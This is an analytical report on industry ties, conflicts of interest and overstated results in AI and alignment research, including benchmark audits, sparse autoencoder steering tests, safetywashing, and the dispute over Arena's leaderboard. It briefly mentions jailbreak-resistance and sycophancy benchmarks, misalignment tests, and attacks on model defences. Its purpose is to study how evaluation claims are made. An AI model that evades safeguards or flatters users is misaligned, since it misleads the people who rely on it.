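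The disclosure line omits most of what a reader would need: the size of her stake, whether the company sells this filter, who chose the attacks, who tuned the rival's product, and whether the company could have stopped publication. Disclosing that she owns 8% of the company selling the filter, and that she tuned both filters herself, would at least direct a reviewer to the baseline. But more detail may not be enough. John and colleagues suspect that journals will have to do more than draw attention to a conflict, for example by bringing in an extra reviewer or a methods specialist when the conflict is serious. In alignment research, that specialist could rerun the comparison with new attacks and equal tuning, so that readers would not have to guess how much to discount the original result.

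Disclosure also lets researchers compare the results of alignment papers by whether an author had equity, however readers react to it in a single paper. Singh and colleagues could recognise the designers of violence risk tools from the authors' names, but shareholdings in a private startup are much harder to find. Researchers cannot reliably make the comparison unless authors declare their shareholdings.

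## Surveys of industry ties and their disclosure in AI research

Several research groups have counted AI researchers' ties to companies, and one has measured how often authors in a neighbouring field leave such ties out of their papers. These counts do not establish whether the ties bias research. Ties could be common, fully declared and harmless, and a single undeclared shareholding could badly distort the one paper a customer relies on. The claims that ties are common, that authors hide them and that they change results therefore need separate evidence. There is plenty of evidence that ties are common, much less about hidden ties, and almost none about the effect of ties on results.

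### How common ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received at least one. When they also counted doctoral fellowships, internships, consulting and past jobs, the share rose to 84% (125 of 148). Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, it was 97% (32 of 33).

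These percentages exclude professors who published too little about their funding, including 118 in the count of grants and awards. The true share for that count would be 29% if none of the 118 had taken company money and 73% if all of them had. The broader measure also counts a student internship from twenty years ago the same as a current consulting contract. The paper compares technology companies with tobacco companies, partly to use readers' gut reaction against tobacco money, but the counts don't depend on that comparison.

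Later surveys covered more institutions. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, searched for the CVs of 681 authors from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. Of the faculty members with information online, 66% had received company funding at some point. The share was 72% in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had won a company scholarship or done a company internship, and the gap between the United States (81%) and Europe (65%) was much smaller than among faculty. The details are somewhat noisy. When another person looked up 20 of the authors again, the two searches agreed 85% of the time on whether an author had company grants and 71% of the time on internships.

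Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 language-processing papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Fewer than 3% of all the papers had only company authors, so most papers with a company author also had authors from outside industry.

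Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest. This measure is both too broad and too narrow for studying founder equity. A doctoral student who lists Microsoft after a summer internship has a conflict by this measure, even if the paper is about Portuguese grammar. The hypothetical professor who owns 8% of a filter company has no conflict if she lists only her university, so any comparison based on affiliations would put her papers in the independent group.

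*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) measured industry funding by what authors acknowledged in papers at ten AI conferences. The share of papers acknowledging company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. These figures are minimums because authors don't always acknowledge their funders. The sample also lacks NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, because the study's database did not cover it.

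| Survey | What counted as a tie | Who or what | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg | An author lists any company | Language-processing papers, 2022 | 36% |
| Abdalla and colleagues | An author lists one of 100 large technology companies | Language-processing papers, 2022 | 14% |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | The paper acknowledges company funding | Papers at AI conferences, 2022 | 9% |
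| Abdalla and colleagues | Any past company grant or award | Faculty authors at ACL 2022 with information online | 66% |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Any past grant or award from 14 companies | Computer science professors with known funding, about 2020 | 52% |

The 36% and 14% figures describe largely the same literature in the same year. Much of the difference arises because Abdalla and colleagues left out private companies such as OpenAI, along with every startup. Surveys of people give higher figures than surveys of papers because people accumulate ties over a career, while a paper shows only the ties its authors mention. None of the five counts includes share ownership.

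There is less data on alignment research specifically. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that 186 of roughly 450 papers on language-model benchmarks had both university and company authors. Strauss and colleagues attributed 383 of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers they studied to companies and 795 to universities. They found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities in generative AI research, but noted that researchers constantly move between them. They classify authors by institution, so a Berkeley professor with a startup counts as academic.

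### How often authors leave ties out

The best measure of undeclared ties comes from a study of social media research, not AI research. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They identified every year in which each author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or published with one of their employees. They used a public database of publications and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked each funding and employment tie by hand. An article had a "disclosable" tie if at least one author's tie fell within the period its journal asks about (three to five years).

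Bak-Coleman and colleagues found disclosable ties for 49% of the articles. A reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%, even after checking affiliations, funding statements and acknowledgements. They found ties for 42% (about 95) of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests.

Those 95 articles don't prove that any author lied. The most common tie was having published with a company employee, and many scientists would not consider a joint paper from three years ago a competing interest. A tie to any of the four companies counted, even if the article was about another company's platform. One author with a tie was enough for an article to count, and only 21% of the authors had one. Some authors who declared no competing interests may also have named a company in their funding statement.

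Authors don't seem to have omitted only ties they considered trivial, since the mix of employment, funding and collaboration ties was similar whether or not articles disclosed them. Disclosure also didn't clearly improve over time.

The method misses many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated how many from the journals' academic editors, some of whom post CVs listing grants that never led to a publication. Public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor (95% interval 5% to 25%). The 49% cannot be too low by the same factor. Many of the missed years probably belong to people already counted, because a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration. The method also cannot detect shares, consulting, board seats or unrestricted gifts, so a researcher with $4 million in Meta shares but no Meta grant, job or co-author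 would count as independent.

About a third of the editors also had industry ties, and none of the published articles disclosed an editor's tie. Ties were about as common among 82 reviewers whom the journals had named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that 80% of the articles had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as these 82. That estimate is much less certain than the 49% figure, because reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

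Three months before this study, its four researchers had argued in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that industry was already manipulating research on its products, so they had a position to defend. They have not released their dataset, because it would identify individuals, so anyone checking the 49% figure would have to rebuild the dataset. Their declaration of interests is unusually full and includes conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

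Alignment researchers may declare even less, because they publish mostly at conferences and as preprints. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the ACL does not require a conflict-of-interest statement from authors. When a conference doesn't require a statement, readers can't infer anything about an author's ties or honesty from a missing one.

A public register lists company payments to American doctors. Of 149 doctors in the register who had written about pelvic mesh implants and received more than $100, only 28 had declared a conflict, according to *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research*. AI research has no such register, though Abdalla and colleagues have called for a central database of researchers' financial relationships with companies.

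### Whether ties change research

Most of the evidence that industry ties change AI research concerns which topics researchers choose. Strauss and colleagues found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers addressed high-stakes problems of AI in use, a small gap in absolute terms. The companies produced 67 such papers in just over five years, and at the universities' rate they would have produced about 93. The gap was wider for misinformation, with eight company papers and 53 university papers.

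Strauss and colleagues infer that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study. For example, a company that investigates how its chatbot misleads patients may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. They also blame a philosophy that puts speculative future catastrophes ahead of present harms. Both explanations are plausible, but their study has no data on why anyone chose a topic. Companies might also write more about alignment because they train models and need them to behave. Since the study compares institutions, it can't show whether an academic who owns company shares chooses different topics from a colleague who doesn't.

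Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern in social media research, where industry ties were more common than expected in work on why people share misinformation and less common in work on how platforms operate. This would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies changed anyone's priorities or supported people whose priorities were already convenient. The second possibility is the selection process that Holman and Bruner modelled.

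There is also evidence against an effect on topics. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found minimal differences in content between joint company-university papers and purely academic ones at two leading AI conferences. Most of the joint papers had academic first authors, so academics may have set the direction. But a comparison of content would not detect a weak baseline or an exaggerated score, since a biased test of a safety filter covers the same topic as a fair one.

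Research with industry ties also gets more attention. Gnewuch and colleagues classified 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 as highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. In social media research, articles with industry ties had about twice the impact of articles without them. Companies have more data and computing power and may support stronger researchers, so the extra citations could be deserved. But if ties bias some papers, the bias will spread further because people read and cite those papers more.

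*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* gives an example from Meta of how industry ties might affect results. When Meta's researchers studied whether its platform improved well-being, they accepted findings with a p-value below 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05. Studies of the platform's effects on the 2020 US election, which Meta carried out with outside academics, used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of comparisons. One estimate suggested that leaving the platform made people less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Its p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not consider it significant. Even after the correction, it would have met the 0.1 threshold used for well-being. However, correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and a few examples that critics selected can't establish a pattern.

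Nobody appears to have checked whether the results of alignment or AI safety papers differ with their authors' financial ties. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This comparison could mislead for founders, because those who started a company after a lucky result would tend to report worse results later, even if owning shares led them to exaggerate.

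It would be better to compare founders' tests of a method with outsiders' tests of the same method, but there may be few outside tests. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the method behind its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a test could be as high as 28%, and only one person did the coding. Outsiders may also have tested some of these methods after the papers were published.

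Undeclared ties would make any such comparison harder. Suppose shares inflate a method's reported lead by five points, and 50 out of 100 papers have an author with shares, but only 20 declare it. The other 80 papers include 30 with undeclared shares, so their average inflation is 1.9 points (30/80 × 5). A researcher who relied on the declarations would measure a difference of 3.1 points instead of five. If only five papers in 100 had an author with shares and two declared it, the measured difference would be almost five points, but the researcher would need a very large sample to find enough declared cases.

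### Counting founders

No one appears to have counted how many alignment academics hold founder equity, either. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) lists companies owned by scientists among the possible sources of industry bias, but the available counts cover jobs. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019) reported that more computing professors were holding joint appointments with companies or taking leave to work at companies and startups. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes research by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that 221 professors at North American universities accepted industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. A professor who keeps her post and owns shares in a startup would not appear in a count of departures.

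A rough count of academic founders should be feasible, because founders usually publicize their role. Someone could list the companies that sell alignment methods or tests, take the founders' names from company websites and news reports, and look for those names on alignment papers. This would give a minimum number of academic founders and show which papers they wrote about their own companies' methods. It would miss advisers and early employees who own shares, and it would rarely show the size of anyone's stake.

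Better disclosure would fill some of these gaps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), written under the conflict-of-interest policies of the research institute RAND, shows how specific a disclosure can be. It states that two authors co-founded the AI security company Irregular and hold equity in it, that several recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and workshops behind the paper. It also names a third author's startup, which develops tools to detect and correct misalignment in AI agents.

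## Audits of how machine-learning results are tested and reported

Machine-learning papers often overstate their results regardless of who writes them, and any effect of founder equity would add to this baseline. Several groups have tried to measure the baseline, some by reading many papers and others by rerunning published methods.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers predict how air or water will flow by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary over space and time. Standard numerical methods are accurate but often slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to solve the equations faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard method on equations related to fluids.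 Of these, 76 claimed that the network did better.

McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether those 76 comparisons were fair. They asked whether each paper had compared the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was efficient for that equation. Accuracy matters because a standard method runs faster if the user accepts a rougher answer. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to get within 0.01% of the true answer, but only one second to get within 1%. A network that gets within 1% in half a second is 200 times faster than the slow run, but only twice as fast as the standard method at the same accuracy.

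Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one of these checks, 14 passed and two were doubtful. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim decided for themselves which standard methods counted as efficient, but they generally gave papers the benefit of the doubt.

They also repeated the comparisons from ten papers, most of them highly cited, with stronger baselines. The standard method beat the network in seven of them. One network reported as 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower, and another reported as 1,000 times faster turned out to be seven times faster. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the field as a whole could have done better or worse.

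Unfavourable results were also scarce. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with 60 papers on a different type of network, already known to be slower than standard methods. Of the papers that reported outperforming standard methods, 80% mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed in the abstract. Only 8% of the papers on the slower networks did so, and 12% mentioned either one anywhere in the paper. Some researchers may have considered speed irrelevant, but readers who relied on these papers would still have learned much more about favourable results than unfavourable ones.

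A safety filter involves a similar trade-off, because setting it to stop more attacks usually makes it refuse more harmless requests. If the hypothetical professor sets her own filter to refuse 5% of harmless requests and a rival's to refuse 1%, hers may stop more attacks even if the two filters are equally good. But the 79% figure may not carry over to alignment research. McGreivy and Hakim blame the weak baselines partly on machine-learning researchers knowing too little about numerical methods, and alignment researchers usually know their rivals' methods better than those researchers know numerical methods.

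### Benchmarks without statistical tests

For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, although the reviewers considered nearly half of the definitions contested. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53% gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

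About 8% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment. These often measured qualities with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. One researcher may count a general explanation of how explosives work as harmful, while another counts only usable instructions. Both definitions are defensible, so a founder could choose the one that favours her product without breaking any rule of the field.

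The lack of statistical tests makes small leads hard to interpret. If one filter stops 85% of 200 attacks and another stops 80% of a separate 200, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 percentage points, so the five-point lead could be chance. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the two percentages.

These figures show how easily an exaggerated result could go unnoticed, but they don't directly measure how often that happens. A 20-point lead on thousands of questions hardly needs a statistical test, and a benchmark with a vague definition can still rank models sensibly. The reviewers also agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, and those may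 be worse documented.

### Sparse autoencoders on trial

Sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tool that performed poorly on *AxBench*, have had an unusually thorough series of outside tests. Wu and colleagues tried to make two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts for each part of the model they tested. Another language model gave each answer a grade of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

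score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any grade is zero, the score is zero, so a model can't do well just by repeating "bridge".

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new steering method | 0.543 |
| Difference in means, a simple steering method | 0.239 |
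| Sparse autoencoders | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues were outsiders to sparse autoencoders, but they were not neutral, because they introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper and Wu had led the earlier work on LoReFT. Both methods beat the autoencoders by a wide margin. They also reported that plain prompting beat both methods, a finding that went against their interest.

Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that poor labels may have hurt the autoencoders' performance. Each feature needs a label for the concept it corresponds to, and they used labels written by a language model. When they Instead used labelled examples to help choose features, the autoencoders became much better at detecting concepts in text, but no better at steering.

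Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered the explanation that the features that respond when a concept appears in the text are rarely the ones that make the model write about it. They discarded features that had little effect on the model's output and reran the *AxBench* test on the larger Gemma model, at two of its layers (successive stages of processing).

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
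|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoders, repeated without discarding features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoders, repeated with the strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original test | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original test | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from feature selection. But the scores rose even when they repeated the test without selection, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the automated judge is inconsistent. Compared with that repeat, whose scores the paper reports, selection improved the score 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31. The comparison with LoRA also gives the autoencoders an advantage, because their average leaves out concepts whose features did not pass selection, while LoRA's average includes them.

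Jørgensen and Hansen got a different result when they repeated the original test. Their scores with the old labels were close to Wu's, and the large improvement came only with their new labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they described simpler concepts. They also found that the judge had given some plainly on-topic answers a zero for concept inclusion. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual statistical methods for choosing features still miss some of the best ones.

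The autoencoders therefore scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues had chosen the features, as an advocate of the high fidelity view would expect. But prompting still did much better than the autoencoders in both later papers, even though the researchers wanted to present the autoencoders more favorably. Prompting's advantage is now much better established than the original figure of 0.165.

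None of the papers presents a product for sale, though they acknowledge research grants and Arad did part of the work during an internship at Amazon. Scores for the same method still differed by a factor of two or three, depending on who chose the features and ran the test. A founder's result could differ from an outsider's by that much even if her shares had no influence on it.

### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

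An alignment method may also score well because the benchmark measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks simply measure general capability. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

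| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks for evading safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |

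Scores on around half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher score on TruthfulQA and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The problem is smaller for a paper that tests a method on one fixed model, because the model is equally capable with and without the method. The problem could return if the professor's filter ran on this year's language model and her rival's ran on last year's.

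A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, since more capable models may actually repeat fewer misconceptions. But Ren and colleagues point out that a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less attention from safety researchers. Their conclusion that measurement should replace much of the theoretical argument about alignment goes well beyond what their correlations can support.

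The paper's authors list affiliations with the non-profit Center for AI Safety and five universities, but no companies. Some of them had helped create benchmarks that they were judging. Dan Hendrycks had led the work on ETHICS, and they found that it tracked capability closely. Alexander Pan had led the work on MACHIAVELLI, a test of how ethically models behave in text-based games, and they found that it did not track capability closely.

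Newer studies suggest that the pattern depends heavily on the benchmark and the models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with Arena's ratings, which are based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had used the same ratings to measure alignment, so researchers don't agree on which of the two the ratings reflect.

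*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that such correlations can be unstable. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and scores on a misalignment test was −0.45. Adding 19 more models weakened it to −0.16. The figures in *Safetywashing* come from a similarly small number of models, all from 2024 or earlier, so they may not hold for current ones.

Safety, too, may be more than one quality. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that the benchmarks measured three separate abilities. One was strictness in refusing requests. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look suspicious. A vendor whose product makes a model refuse more requests, harmful or not, could appear to have made the model safer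 by reporting its HarmBench results and leaving out those from OR-Bench-Hard.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios and found that models that did well in one area of alignment tended to do well in the others. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged all the scenarios, so a bias towards a certain model's writing style could have raised that model's grades in every area. The judge's grades agreed well with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.84), and Petrova and Burden found almost no favouritism towards other Claude models. But the judge and the raters often gave different reasons for their grades, especially for failures. Petrova and Burden both work at Prolific, the company through which they recruited the raters.

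A claim that a method makes models "safer" means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used. The choice of benchmark can matter more than exaggerating a score by a few points, and a founder who knows the benchmarks well is in a good position to choose a favorable one.

### Developers' scores and outside tests

A more direct way to measure overstatement is to compare a developer's score with an outsider's score for the same system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, states that outside testers have found some models doing worse than their developers reported. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored lower on a benchmark than the company had first implied. The survey also mentions accusations, which Meta disputed, that the company used specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards and may have trained it on test questions.

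Reported cases of models scoring lower in outside tests don't show the average gap between developers' scores and outsiders' scores. A model that scores five points lower in an outside test is more likely to be reported than one that scores the same, so a collection of reported cases will make developers look worse than they are. Stanford HAI gives no average, and calculating a fair one would require a list of all the models that both developers and outsiders had tested.

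A gap between a developer's reported score and an independent result can also have innocent causes. The developer may have used different prompts, allowed the model more computing time per question, or tested a version it never released. According to Stanford HAI, non-standard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable. Luck also contributes to the gap if the developer reported the best of several variants.

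Published defences against attacks on AI models have also often done worse when outsiders tested them than in the papers that introduced them.

Audits can also exaggerate. Stanford HAI's survey lists "error rates up to 42%" in widely used benchmarks among its main findings, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means that a method picked out the 50 most suspicious questions and that 42% of those, or 21, really were invalid. GSM8K has more than a thousand test questions, so the error rate for the whole benchmark could be far lower. The figure doesn't obviously promote a product. This looks like ordinary overstatement, in which the most striking number is featured without its qualification.

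### Where the authors' shares would appear

These audits provide good evidence that overstatement is common, but little evidence of what causes it. McGreivy and Hakim attribute it to researchers being free to make choices after seeing their results, to journals and conferences preferring positive findings, and to well-meaning enthusiasm. They also mention well-paid industry jobs that depend on machine learning being useful for science. Hoping for such a job is an industry tie, but they did not test whether researchers who hoped for one used weaker baselines.

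None of the audits appears to record whether authors own shares in a company that could benefit from the result. McGreivy and Hakim scored each paper's baseline but did not assess its authors' finances. *Measuring what Matters* comes closest because it distinguishes university authors from company authors. Its data are public, so anyone could check whether mixed teams use statistical tests less often than purely academic ones. That check would still miss founders who list only their university as their affiliation.

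Adding founder equity to an audit like this would take some care. Suppose 20 of the 76 fluid papers had an author with shares in a company selling the method, and 18 of those (90%) used a weak baseline, compared with 42 of the other 56 (75%). This split is invented, though it matches the real total of 60 papers with weak baselines. The 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A larger sample would be of limited help because weak baselines are so common. If 79% of papers by authors without shares have one, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.27, even if every founder's paper has one too. A founder might exaggerate twice as much as her colleagues, and her paper would still count as just one more with a weak baseline.

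Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing how much the advantages that founders and other inventors claim for their methods shrink in outside tests. The conflicting results for sparse autoencoders suggest that more than one outside team should test each method, because a single team that chose poor settings could make an accurate founder look biased.

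## The case of Arena, a Berkeley spinoff paid by companies it ranks

Outside tests cost money, and the companies most eager to pay for them are often those whose products are being tested. Arena has this problem because some of its customers make the AI models it ranks. The university where Arena began has also invested in it.

### From student project to $3.1 billion company

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 as a side project while they were doctoral students at UC Berkeley, according to Contrary Research. They worked closely with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In April 2025 the project became a company called LMArena, with Angelopoulos as chief executive, Chiang as chief technology officer and Stoica as co-founder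 and adviser. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile written for investors, states that the project had no revenue before it became a company. It also gives the valuation for the first funding round, which LMArena announced in May 2025. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports the second round, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports the third.

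| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments | $600 million |
| September 2025 | First paid product, AI Evaluations | |
| January 2026 | $150 million from investors led by Felicis and UC Investments | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Annualised revenue reaches $100 million | |
| October 2026 | $200 million from investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion |

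Annualised revenue is recent sales projected over a full year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that the chief executive acknowledged this income is not recurring and depends on how much customers use the service.

The paid service gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Sacra reports that developers pay by the number of "battles" (head-to-head comparisons) they want. The users who vote are unpaid but use the models for free. Anyone can read the leaderboards without paying.

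Few companies build leading AI models, so losing one as a customer could hurt Arena. A developer that dislikes its ranking can buy fewer battles the next month. But Arena has a strong reason to be fair. If people thought its rankings were for sale, a high rank would be worth little, even to the companies paying. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports that Arena calls its position "structural neutrality".

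### The university as investor

UC Investments, which co-led the first two rounds, is the University of California system's asset management arm, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It isn't among the investors named in the October round, but it may still hold its earlier shares.

UC Investments bought its shares with cash instead of receiving them as part payment for a licence, and the size of its stake does not appear to be public. If each of the three valuations includes the money raised in that round, and only later rounds diluted its stake, every $10 million it put into the first round was worth about $44 million on paper by October 2026.

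The university's investment in Arena creates an institutional conflict of interest. When LMArena announced the first round, the university's chief investment officer presented the investment partly as support for innovation from university laboratories such as Berkeley's. The university also employed Stoica, a co-founder of the company, and might have to manage his conflict of interest while having a financial interest in the company itself. A Berkeley researcher who reported a flaw in Arena's rankings would also be criticising one of the university's investments. The risk is smaller if the investment office and the campus make their decisions separately. There is no evidence that the university has interfered with Arena's rankings or with research about them.

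### Twenty-seven private variants

The most detailed criticism of Arena appeared in April 2025, the month it became a company. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data was public, but they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They asked the anonymous models who had made them and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They acknowledge that this method can produce errors.

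"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The paper found none from academic laboratories. Developers could test several variants at once and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped, so they could release only the one that scored best.

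Singh, Nan and colleagues could not measure what Meta gained because they could not see the private variants' scores. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation instead. In the main text, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, but in a summary box, testing 10 variants raised it by about 100. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because the gain grows with the number of variants.

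To see what those points mean, suppose model *i* has strength πᵢ. Arena's ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The score is a logarithm of this strength. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Ignoring ties, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

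They also ran a small test on the live site, submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Besides criticizing private testing, "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's battles, which developers can use to improve their models. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

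### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. Its strongest objection is that the estimated gain came from a simulation that drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so it was weak evidence about the real site. Arena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

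A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the variants' scores differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points of score. The best of 50 equally good variants would then score about 14 points too high on average, which is close to Arena's 11.

The simulated gains are larger because the simulated variants also differ in quality. Arena argues that helping a developer find its best model is good, which is a fair defence of the gain that comes from real differences in quality. But a rival that tested only one version had less chance to find the one Arena's users like most, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each company tested.

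New votes also remove the luck more slowly than the reply implies. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release. If 2,000 votes from before the release still count, half of the excess due to luck remains when the label comes off. Calculating the score only from votes cast after the release would remove all of it, on average.

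Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can submit two copies and keep the higher score benefits from that noise. The intervals extend about 20 points either side of each score, and the expected benefit from submitting two copies is small, about 6 points.

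Arena also denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh, Nan and colleagues count only four Cohere variants, submitted for their experiment, but their figure covers a shorter period and leaves out image models. Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants. The old version evidently hadn't made this clear, so smaller developers may not have known this was allowed.

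The dispute over data is partly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* separates models that are fully open source (8.9%) from those whose developers release only the trained weights (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly. It said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, which explains some of the imbalance, but a developer whose model appears more often still collects more data.

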